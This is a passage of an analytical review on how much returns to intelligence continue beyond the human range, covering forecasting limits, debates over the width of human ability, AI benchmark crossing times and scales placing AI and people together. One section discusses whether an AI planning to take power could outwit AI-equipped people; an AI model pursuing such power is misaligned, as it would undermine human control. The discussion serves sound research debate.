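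The room for improvement above human performance varies by task. Katja Grace calls it headroom in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which lists possible gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival. Noughts and crosses has none, since a careful person already plays it perfectly. Forks have little, because existing forks provide almost all the value a fork could. Weather forecasts may have little because the weather is chaotic. Grace expects more headroom where people use clumsy methods, as they do in mental arithmetic, and where speed is valuable and thinking takes most of the time. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but considers the question open.

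### How near human forecasters are to the limit

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but denies that people must be close to them. These limits are central for him because he treats intelligence as a kind of prediction. He considers an agent intelligent to the extent that it can learn from few observations which actions will best serve its goals.

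His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch or Greece leaving the European Union. The best participants, known as superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. Most superforecasters had no special expertise in the subjects they forecast.

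At the end of the first year, superforecasters had an average error of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others, on a scale where guessing 50% every time scores 0.5. (This scale counts the error on both outcomes, so its figures are double those in the examples above.) Compared with always guessing 50%, superforecasters cut the error by half and the others by about a quarter. Teams whose members shared information also did better than individuals with similar training.

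Sotala suggests that AI could go further than the best humans because, according to psychological research on experts, people can mentally simulate only about three causes and six steps at a time. One professor predicted Poland's move to a market economy fairly well using just inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate, while less skilled experts could name only inflation and unemployment and built no simulation. If one more variable and a few more steps make such a difference, a system that can keep track of hundreds might do much better. But the first few variables might equally carry most of the information, and the Polish case doesn't show which is true.

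The superforecasters are good evidence that ordinary participants were far from the limit. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction concerns trained people in teams with simple tools. Superforecasters belong to that group, so their lead over everyone else does not show how much more accurate a forecaster could be. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, but this finding also compares humans with each other and does not show how much ability beyond the human range would improve accuracy.

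The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this view using the history of forecasting. Someone looking for the limit of forecasting in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits, in 2010 to individual superforecasters, and in 2020 to teams of superforecasters without software. Each answer would have been wrong, and the project sees no reason to think that the current best is the limit.

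The fact that records keep falling doesn't show that large gains remain, because records also keep falling, by smaller amounts each time, in tasks where performance is approaching a limit. The argument that a limit exactly at the human best would be a coincidence doesn't show this either. The AI Futures Project grants that there may not be much room left to improve in forecasting and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

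Daniel Reeves thinks people may already be close to the limit of forecasting. He co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. It found that markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% in predicting American football and 6% in predicting film takings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately make matches hard to predict, for instance by capping salaries to keep teams evenly matched. On geopolitical questions, professional forecasters improve on blind guessing by about three times as much as the markets did in sport. Reeves and his co-authors had partly anticipated this objection by repeating the analysis using only matches between winning and losing teams, and the markets' advantage was still small.

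The blog's author gives a 70% chance that AI will eventually forecast far better than people, and tries to estimate how much better by analogy with past advances. One estimate is that the best AI will improve on top forecasters by as much as markets improved on simple models. Another is based on the lead of Samotsvety, an elite team, over ordinary professionals. A third is based on chess, where computers can now give the best players a handicap of more than two pawns and still win. If a market of skilled human forecasters gives an event a 50% chance and the event later happens, the three estimates imply that the AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%.

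If the AI's probabilities are accurate on average, these figures amount to cutting the expected squared error from 0.25 to between 0.23 and 0.19. The calculations are rough, as their author admits, and the analogies assume that a substantial advance is still to come. Even the most optimistic of them leaves three quarters of the error. AI forecasters were still slightly behind the professionals when the post appeared, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was still unresolved.

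### What a small edge is worth

A small improvement in accuracy can be very valuable to someone who can use it many times. Suppose a player repeatedly bets the same small stake, either doubling it or losing it, and wins 51% of the time. After 100 bets, the player has about a 54% chance of being ahead. The chance rises to about 73% after 1,000 bets and about 98% after 10,000, even though the outcome of any single bet is still mostly luck.

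The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whose work Sotala discusses, call poker and warfare both uncertain and highly valid, meaning that some moves reliably improve a player's chances even though nobody can be sure of the outcome. They consider long-term political forecasting, by contrast, close to impossible. They note that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could have predicted how.

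Greater ability can therefore bring large returns despite high irreducible error in trading, advertising or online fraud, where an AI could make thousands of similar decisions. But this holds only if the bets are numerous and mostly independent, and opponents don't learn to avoid them. A government that decides once whether to go to war is much closer to the player with a single bet, for whom a 51% chance of winning is hardly better than a coin toss.

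### Clever people without power

The strategies of companies and countries consist largely of such rare, long-term decisions. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that superior intelligence helps least with these decisions. Sophisticated methods beat simple ones at predicting the weather a few days ahead, but over longer periods even the best model does no better than the historical average. They expect the same in human affairs, where a plan's results also depend on many unpredictable people. If they are right, AI would be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

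They also think the usual comparison is wrong, because an AI that planned to take power would face people equipped with AI tools for engineering, security and research. To win, it would need better long-term strategy than those people. They expect that a company run entirely by AI would have only a slight advantage over a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance test:

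| Occupation | SDs above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about 3 SDs above average. In fact, the heads of large companies score lower than doctors, who earn much less. Companies could in theory be making a mistake by not hiring cleverer executives, but Barak and Edelman find this implausible given how well the job pays.

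The table is weaker evidence than it looks because, like the Swedish study of top earners, it gives the average ability of people at the top rather than the chance that people of a given ability get there. Suppose the scores of large-company executives follow a bell curve centered 0.85 SD above average, with the same spread as everyone else's. A man's chance of holding such a job would then rise along a convex curve, multiplying by about 2.3 with each SD of ability, and a man 3 SDs above average would be about 13 times as likely to hold one as an average man. The top 0.1% by ability would still hold only about 1% of the jobs, because so few men score that high.

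If the executives' scores vary less than this, the advantage of the very able is smaller and might reverse at the top. We can't determine whether that is so from the averages, but they do show that executives' ability rises with company size, the opposite of what we would expect if ability mattered less in jobs with wider consequences. Doctors' high scores also partly reflect the entry rules, because medical schools select students by grades and examinations and boards don't choose executives that way.

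Grace offers broader evidence. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, does not have major influence in the world. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but do not control them. She also points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of his time, worked on it.

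These examples are reasonable evidence that money, allies, trust and accumulated knowledge often matter more than individual cleverness. An AI only somewhat more capable than the best humans would probably need them too. But applying this conclusion to a much more capable AI also requires extrapolating from human data, in the opposite direction from Greenblatt's extrapolation. It assumes that a curve that looks flat among people stays flat beyond them. If the lack of observations at 9 SDs is a reason to reject the exponential curve for research taste, it is an equally good reason to doubt a flat curve for leadership at that level.

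The argument from unpredictability does not have this weakness, because it does not rely on the scores of Swedish executives. If events ten years away are truly unpredictable, no mind can predict them, however able. So the case for a flat curve in long-term strategy depends mainly on how much of the prediction error is irreducible, and less on who currently runs companies.

### Large effects without much greater intelligence

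Smith accepts that returns to individual intelligence may already be levelling off, and that AI may never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. He still expects AI to raise productivity enormously, partly because companies can run as many copies as they have hardware for.

He also expects AI to pick up practical knowledge that no single person holds. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss could explain how, because the skill is made up of many small tricks spread among many employees. An AI with sensors throughout a factory could record these tricks, suggest changes and learn from the results much faster than the staff. It would need to attend to huge amounts of data, but it wouldn't need to reason more deeply than a person.

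Smith's most speculative suggestion is that some parts of the world follow regularities too complicated for people to grasp or explain, which he calls cloud laws. Linguists looked for simple laws of human communication for decades with little success, and language models then learned to converse without them. Economies, politics or turbulent air might also follow cloud laws. If so, some of the error that Narayanan and Kapoor consider irreducible comes from patterns that people can't see, and trained humans are near the limit only for patterns they can understand.

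## The view that the human range is too narrow to tell us much

Forecasts of steep returns to ability and forecasts of flat ones both start from differences among people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks those differences are too small to support either. In his view, humans span only a small part of the possible range of ability, so we can learn very little about returns far outside the human range from measurements within it, however precise they are.

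### Yudkowsky's scale

People deal socially only with other people, so they tend to picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" at one end to Einstein at the other. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a different line, which has the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and continues far to the right.

He measures distance by brain design. Einstein's brain and the village idiot's have the same parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ only in minor adjustments. He thinks the difference in design between the idiot's brain and a chimpanzee's is far greater.

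The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky would put imaginary machines there, such as a planet-sized computer. He admits that science fiction examples are not evidence. His better argument for room above Einstein is that evolution shaped the brain for hunting and arguing over shares of meat. Multiplying two three-digit numbers in one's head takes full concentration, even with trillions of connections between brain cells at work.

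In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky extends the scale of intelligence below humans to mouse, lizard, spider, bacterium and finally a rock at zero. He thought AI was then somewhere below the mouse, climbing slowly but steadily, though it seemed stuck to people who considered only the human range. On this view, an AI that reached the bottom of the human range would soon pass the top, and data on human ability and output would cover only a small part of its path.

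### What keeps people alike

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky argues mainly from genetics that people share one brain design. Suppose a new piece of brain machinery works only when six genes are present together, and each gene occurs independently in 10% of people. One person in a million would have all six, and would pass on only about half of them to each child. The genes would therefore bring their carriers almost no benefit, and natural selection could not spread them as a set.

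Complex machinery has to evolve one gene at a time. Each gene must become common before selection can strongly favour the next one that depends on it. By the time the machinery is complete, nearly everyone has it, and the remaining variation consists of small, independent changes, like differences in feather smoothness among birds that all have wings. On this view, Einstein had the same cognitive machinery as other people and was lucky in a dozen or so of these small changes.

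One reader objected that a gene that depends on another can spread when only 20% of the population carries the second gene, and that some species keep several distinct forms. Yudkowsky does state his rule too strictly, but these objections give little reason to think that the most able people have a brain organ that others lack.

People also stay close together in ability because the effects of many small genetic differences mostly cancel out. If 10,000 genetic variants were each carried by half of all people and each added the same small amount to ability, the average person would have 5,000 of them, and the SD would be half the square root of 10,000, or 50. The most able of eight billion people would be about 6.3 SDs above average, with roughly 5,300 variants. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 SDs above average.

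Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* reports a real estimate that matches this invented example. Stephen Hsu calculated that genetic engineering could in principle produce people about 100 SDs above average. Nobody has come close to testing this, and the genetic effects might stop adding up long before that point. But if they add up even roughly, everyone who has ever lived falls within a small part of the range that human genes alone could produce.

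Human brain size also has physical limits. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. In a sample of 46 men that Alexander cites, brain volume ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, so the largest brain was only 1.4 times the size of the smallest. No researcher has a brain three times the normal size, so human ability-output curves include no data on one.

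Yudkowsky doubts that childbirth tightly limits human brain size today. Some people with unusually large heads were born without their mothers dying, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He infers that evolution has not strongly favored bigger brains recently. Bigger brains could still be useful for science, because evolution selects for reproduction rather than scientific discovery, and John von Neumann, for example, had only one child.

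Schooling narrows differences in skill while raising the average. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled many studies in 2018 and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points. Teaching has also spread reading to nearly everyone. Matthew Barnett's essay *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019) quotes the educator Sal Khan, who says that about 15% of people in Western Europe could read 400 years ago. Khan suspects that an educated person of the time would have guessed that perhaps 20% or 30% were capable of learning to read.

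A curve drawn 400 years ago would have shown an enormous difference in output between people who could read and people who couldn't, and an observer might have attributed it to inborn ability. Modern curves mostly describe people who have had years of similar teaching, so they show what ability adds to that teaching. An AI's training is very different.

Because hiring is selective, a study of one profession may cover little of the range of ability found among all people. If ability follows a bell curve and a profession admits only people more than one SD above the general average, the SD among its members is about 0.45 of the SD in the whole population. The mismatch between SDs that Greenblatt acknowledged would then be more than twofold.

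### The case that the range is wide

*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, disputes the view that the human range is narrow, comparing how well people perform rather than how their brains are built. On most tasks, some people can do almost nothing, some are world champions, and others fall in between. In one year's Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, even though all of them had been good enough to be hired.

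In other areas too, similar designs can perform very differently. Runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest cover a mile in about a quarter of the time mediocre runners need.

AI Impacts also looked at how long AI took to cross the human range. If the range were very narrow, a steadily improving program should have crossed it quickly.

| Game | Part of the human range crossed | Time taken |
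|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating of 1300 to world champion, about 2800 | About 40 years |
| Go | Most of the span from beginner to top professional | About 25 years |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur to one of the best players ever | About 40 years (1952–1994) |
| *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show | Lower champion level to above the best human | 2 or 3 years |

The *Jeopardy!* figure covers only the top of the range, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range would have taken at least a decade. These cases are good counterexamples to the idea that a machine must go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's almost at once. However, nearly all of them are board games, and Yudkowsky's scale is meant to describe general intelligence.

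Barnett thinks the two sides are partly talking about different things, competence and the ability to learn. Magnus Carlsen would easily beat Barnett at chess, but Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five and Barnett has hardly played at all. Their ability to learn may differ much less than their competence. The program AlphaGo needed about 100 million games to reach the level of the Go champion Lee Sedol, who had played only about 50,000, so it learned far less from each game.

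Barnett accepts that practice can't explain everything, since some people seem unable to learn calculus however hard they try. He suggests imagining 100 identical machines that make widgets, then breaking one random part in each. Some machines will stop, some will slow down and others will carry on as before, although their designs are still almost the same. Harmful genetic mutations could affect brains in a similar way.

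*Making or breaking a thinking machine*, by AI Impacts, gave the same explanation earlier. New mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ noticeably in ability whether or not the brain was easy to improve. Breaking a machine is also much easier than building a better one. AI Impacts concludes that a genius's brain may be harder to design than an idiot's, even if the two have much the same design.

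AI Impacts rejects the claim that the human range is narrow but agrees with Yudkowsky that the range is a poor guide to AI. It argues that we should expect a wide range whether making a mind smarter is easy or hard, so the width of the range is little evidence of the difficulty.

### Faster crossings

Recent AI systems have moved through parts of the human range much faster than chess programs did. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 game-like puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) in March, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1%. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

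OpenAI's next models improved rapidly on the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, The Decoder reported, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November, according to an ARC Prize result quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

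How testers connect a model to the puzzles greatly affects its score. In July, the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also do badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company let the model keep its reasoning and summarise its earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported.

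A score of 70% does not mean that the model beats 70% of people. The clearest human comparison comes from ARC Prize, which reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. On this one kind of puzzle, AI therefore went from far below ordinary people to better than the median person in only about six months, crossing the lower half of the human range very quickly. This comparison does not measure how far the best puzzle-solvers are above the median.

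### Why crossing times are ambiguous

The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on the width of the range and on how fast AI is improving:

crossing time = width of the human range ÷ speed of AI progress

Chess programs gained 1,500 Elo points in about 40 years, or roughly 38 points a year. If they had improved ten times as fast, they would have crossed the same range in four years, even though human players would have differed just as much. Go programs took decades to cover most of the human range, but AlphaGo Zero passed through the top of it in about a day, in the training run that Greenblatt used. That run isn't directly comparable to the field's decades of progress, because AlphaGo Zero's designers had learned from earlier programs. Still, the faster crossing was not due to a narrowing of the range of human skill.

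Computer chess improved slowly partly because early programs searched through possible moves and replies to a fixed depth, as a reader of Alexander's post pointed out. If each position allows 30 moves and a program checks them all, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much computing. If computers double in speed every two years, a 30-fold speedup takes about ten years. Good human players recognise at once that most moves are bad, so they consider far fewer, and AlphaGo learned to do something similar.

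When ARC-AGI-3 came out, AI companies had far more computing power and money than the chess programmers ever had. The sixtyfold difference between eight months and 40 years therefore doesn't show that people differ sixty times less at puzzles than at chess.

The choice of tasks may also make crossings look slower than they usually are. Another of Alexander's readers observed that people mostly stage contests between humans and computers on tasks where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like adding up spreadsheets. AI Impacts had not investigated arithmetic when it compiled its list, and computers probably crossed the human range in arithmetic so quickly that few people thought of it as a contest.

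Forecasters can remove part of the problem by measuring how much computing power AI needs to cross the range, rather than how many years. Greenblatt did this when he estimated how many SDs AI gains per tenfold rise in computing power. The amount needed still changes when someone finds a better algorithm. AI Impacts adds that past crossing times become less informative if AI starts to improve in a different way, for instance by doing its own research.

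### What human curves hold fixed

Even if human ability varied more widely, a curve measured among people would also depend on everything those people have in common. Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique. In the decades before the 1970s, there seemed to be a stable relation between higher inflation and lower unemployment. But economists had observed it while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation, and the relation shifted.

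Yudkowsky applies the critique to forecasts about technology. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes how fast human engineers improved chips. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why the same curve should continue after machines with a billion times as much computing power took over the engineering. If the engineers ran on faster and faster chips, the doubling time would probably shrink.

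Human ability-output curves have the same weakness. Everyone in the data has a human body, sleeps and works for only part of the day. They can sign contracts, own patents and be held responsible for mistakes. Colleagues and customers trust them somewhat before they have proved themselves. Their abilities also tend to rise together, so someone who scores high on a pattern test usually writes and plans better than average. This need not be true of an AI.

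In symbols, output depends on ability *a* and on these other conditions *c*. A study of people measures

output = *f*(*a*, *c*₀)

where *c*₀ stands for the conditions that all the workers share. A forecast for AI needs *f* at a higher *a* and also at a different *c*. More data on people can improve the estimate of how output changes with *a*, but none of it reveals what happens when *c* changes.

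Suppose one engineer produces 10 sound designs a day and a more able colleague produces 13. Their company trusts them both and uses every design. An AI produces 100 designs a day, but the company doesn't trust it and has only one person to check its work. That person can check 12 designs a day, so only 12 get used. If the company later trusts the AI and lets it work through the night, output could rise to several hundred. The two engineers' figures would be the same in both cases.

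An AI could therefore produce more than the human curve predicts because it never tires, or less because it lacks legal standing or people's trust.

The economist Bryan Caplan unintentionally gave a good example in a 2013 Econlib post. He doubted that a very intelligent machine would make itself more intelligent, because even clever people who spend their lives studying intelligence don't seem to get any cleverer. A reader replied that people have no effective way to change how their own brains work, whereas a machine with access to its source code might. Caplan's observation is correct, but it only covers people who lack that ability.

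Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky on this subject, defends the use of measured trends. He argues that new theories are easy to invent and that people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. He prefers to compare the arrival of advanced AI with earlier jumps in growth, such as the beginnings of farming and industry. Yudkowsky replies that people who reason this way choose different comparisons and get different answers, and gives the example of Kurzweil, for whom the obvious comparison was Moore's law. Yudkowsky does accept that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

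Hanson's warning is a good reason to distrust any precise alternative to the human curve, including Yudkowsky's, but it does not make the human curve more reliable when the shared conditions change. How much less reliable the curve becomes probably varies by field. A curve for mathematicians might still apply fairly well to AI, since a proof is correct whoever wrote it. A curve for politicians or chief executives seems much less likely to apply, because it depends heavily on whom people are willing to follow.

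Yudkowsky looks instead to evolution, which covers more of his line. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he thinks they also use better methods. If our ancestors had already been clever enough to catch all the deer they needed, and more thinking would have gained them little, then a mutation that made thinking more efficient should have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy. Their brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have continued to be useful over millions of years, with no sharp levelling off in its benefits.

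This argument avoids relying on the narrow human range, but it doesn't supply a usable curve. Yudkowsky himself says it gives almost no numbers. In addition, the payoff was survival and children, which may have depended on outwitting rivals who were getting smarter too. Returns to intelligence in such a contest could stay high even if returns in science were falling.

### Do small differences imply large returns?

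Forecasters who extend human curves can reply that the narrowness of the human range supports their case. If Einstein's brain was almost the same as everyone else's and he still achieved far more, then tiny improvements bring enormous returns, and large improvements should bring even larger ones. The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* (2024) argues this, saying that Einstein was only a bit better than the other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, and that his brain did not need three times as much training as a normal physics professor's.

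Whether this view is right depends on what it means to call the human range "tiny". In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) explains that IQ can't settle this, because the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by the test-makers' design. Alexander runs into the same problem with a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger by ratio (5 times against 3 times), but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger by subtraction (5 points against 2).

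An invented case shows how much the unit matters. Suppose a top scientist produces ten times as much as an average one, is 5 standard deviations higher in ability, and has a brain with 25% more neurons. A forecaster can use these figures to predict the gain from an AI with ten times the training compute or ten times the neurons of an earlier one. The prediction assumes that equal steps, or equal ratios, always multiply output by the same factor.

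| Unit | Gap between the two scientists | Predicted gain in the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| SDs, at Greenblatt's 1.2 per tenfold rise in compute | 5 SDs | 1.7 times |
| Neurons | 25% more | About 20 billion times |
| Compute used in learning | No difference | No answer |

Measured in standard deviations, the gap between the scientists covers most of the upper half of the human range, and the forecast is modest. The forecast based on neurons is absurd because it depends on brain size causing the whole difference in output. Brain size has a correlation of about 0.3 with IQ, so it accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann was far more than twice as productive as an average person without having a brain twice as large, and sensibly concludes that something other than size was responsible.

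The forecaster cannot calculate a value for the compute row because that would require dividing by zero. If both brains learned for about the same number of years on about the same hardware, their different output shows that something other than compute matters, but not what effect more compute would have.

Part of the gap in output may not come from ability, however ability is measured. Lewis gives the example of the footballer Zinedine Zidane, who did not run ten times faster or kick the ball ten times harder than a typical professional. The best players still win far more titles and earn far more money, partly because winners take most of the rewards. In science, too, most of the credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first. If a rival would have made the same discovery two years later, the first scientist only brought it forward by two years, a much smaller contribution than their fame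 suggests.

The reply's remaining claim is that small changes in a brain's design can greatly increase its output. This is plausible, but how far such changes can continue depends on why people differ in ability. If the most able people are simply those whose brains have the fewest faults, the gains would end once the last faults were repaired, and going further would require a better design. If people differ because of thousands of variants whose effects add up, as in the example with 10,000 variants, the same kind of improvement could continue far beyond the ability of anyone alive. The curve relating human ability to output could look the same in both cases.

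## Can AI ability be placed on a human scale?

To read an AI's output off a human curve, a forecaster must first place the AI on the ability axis. Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project both expressed its position in standard deviations (SDs), which assumes that a single number can describe the ability of an AI and of a person. Researchers can partly check this assumption, because AI models have taken dozens of benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed scoring method) and people have taken some of the same ones.

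### One scale for AI models

A single benchmark can distinguish models only within a narrow range of ability, because weak models all score near 0% on a hard test and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, an early version of which combined 39 benchmarks.

The index relies on models that have taken several tests. For example, in scores published by Epoch AI, the small model Llama 2-7B got 17% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and GPT-4 got 92%. On a mock version of the AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, GPT-4 got 1% and GPT-5 got 87%. GPT-4's two scores suggest that the mock AIME is much harder than GSM8K. GPT-5 must therefore be far more capable than Llama 2-7B, even if the two never took the same test.

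The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues. They give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability (*C*) equals the benchmark's difficulty (*D*) should score 50%. The slope (*α*) controls how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

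Only differences between capabilities have meaning in this formula, because adding 10 to every *C* and every *D* would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A point on this index is therefore one-twentieth of the distance between those two models and, unlike an IQ point, is not based on the spread of scores among people.

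Equal gains on the index need not be equal gains on other measures. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a 5-point gain went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would then correspond to tasks about 16 times as long. Steady progress on the index would therefore look exponential when measured by time horizon, as happens with SDs and ranks.

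The formula predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, but some models have clear specialities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. They acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what an AI can do.

### Adding people to the scale

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to this scale by treating groups of people as if they were AI models. The lab collected human scores that other researchers had published and sorted them into groups. "Average humans" were mostly paid online workers, "skilled generalists" included PhD students answering questions outside their field, "domain experts" were specialists, and "top performers" were the few people with exceptional scores.

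With all the benchmarks included, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. Average humans had mostly taken tests of common sense, which are easy for people but were hard for AI for a long time. Because the index's difficulty estimates depend mainly on AI scores, these tests were rated as hard and the people who passed them as very capable. Skilled generalists had mostly taken difficult science tests. On one of these, GPQA Diamond, they scored 22%, which is worse than guessing.

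The lab then dropped 8 of the 38 benchmarks, leaving mainly technical and scientific ones, and got a sensible order. The figures below use Ho and colleagues' original units, before Epoch AI rescaled them.

| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
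| Top performer | 4.53 |

This order is weak evidence that people and AI share a scale, because the lab had removed the tests on which they most obviously didn't share one. But missing data caused part of the original problem. Nobody had given the average humans the hardest science tests, so the data didn't show that they would fail. When the lab filled some gaps with estimated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average humans, though the average humans still ranked too high.

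Most groups had only two to four scores. The lab's forecast that AI would reach the top performers in October 2027 depends on that group's two scores, both 90%. One came from the top human player on GeoBench, an image-based benchmark, and the other from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on a set of maths problems. The generalists' score of 40% on the same problems came from one computer science student. Both maths scores covered problems of every level, but the lab compared them with AI scores on the hardest level only.

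One reader objected that average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs, even though AI had supposedly surpassed them. The lab replied that its scale covers only closed-ended test questions, and that matching experts on such questions doesn't mean AI can replace them at work.

### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026 the lab published a new version that gives each person or AI four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has four weights, which show how much it draws on each ability:

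expected score = *g* + (1 − *g*) × S(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄ − *d*)

Here *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the abilities, *w*₁ to *w*₄ are the weights, *d* is the difficulty and *g* is the score from guessing. S is the same S-shaped curve as in the index. The lab used a computer to find the four abilities instead of choosing them in advance, then named each one after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

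The best AI models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, with a probability of 85% to 95%. The best model scored 95% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 81% for experts in the field, and 81% on a chemistry test where experts scored 43%. But every model since 2023 also ranked above the human groups, including early ones that were certainly not better scientists than the experts. The lab's explanation is that these tests reward broad recall across a whole field.

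AI had probably passed average humans on abstract puzzles, which the lab called fluid intelligence, but remained below the experts. It was about level with skilled generalists on agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks on a computer. The fourth skill covered older question-answering tests that nobody had given to the latest models, so the human lead there is weak evidence about current AI.

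The four-skill version was much better than a single index at predicting scores the lab had held back. This is good evidence that one number is not enough to describe people and AI together, but the human groups' exact positions are much less certain. The lab had scores for only 6% of the cells in its grid of test-takers and benchmarks, and it had to estimate four abilities from about six scores for the average test-taker.

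With so little data, many combinations of abilities and weights fit equally well, and repeated runs produced two different sets of skills. The lab therefore imposed two assumptions. The first required domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at every skill, and committees to be at least as good as their members. The second was that each new model in a family, such as GPT, would improve on the last unless the scores showed otherwise. The runs still produced different sets of skills when the lab imposed only the first assumption, but all ten produced the same four skills when it imposed both.

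The rule about people probably explains much of the experts' lead on abstract puzzles. The lab's data include domain experts' scores only in science and mathematics, not on the puzzle tests that define this skill. The data therefore don't show that experts are at least as good at puzzles as generalists, though they may well be.

The ten runs also differed in where they placed people relative to AI. In six, AI had passed average humans on puzzles and was level with skilled generalists on agentic work. In the other four, AI was still below average humans on puzzles but close to passing every human group on agentic work. Both versions fit the scores equally well. Only the science result was nearly the same in all ten. The puzzle result is probably out of date, because the lab finished its analysis in late August, just before GPT-6 Astra's large gains on ARC-AGI-3.

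### The argument against a single line

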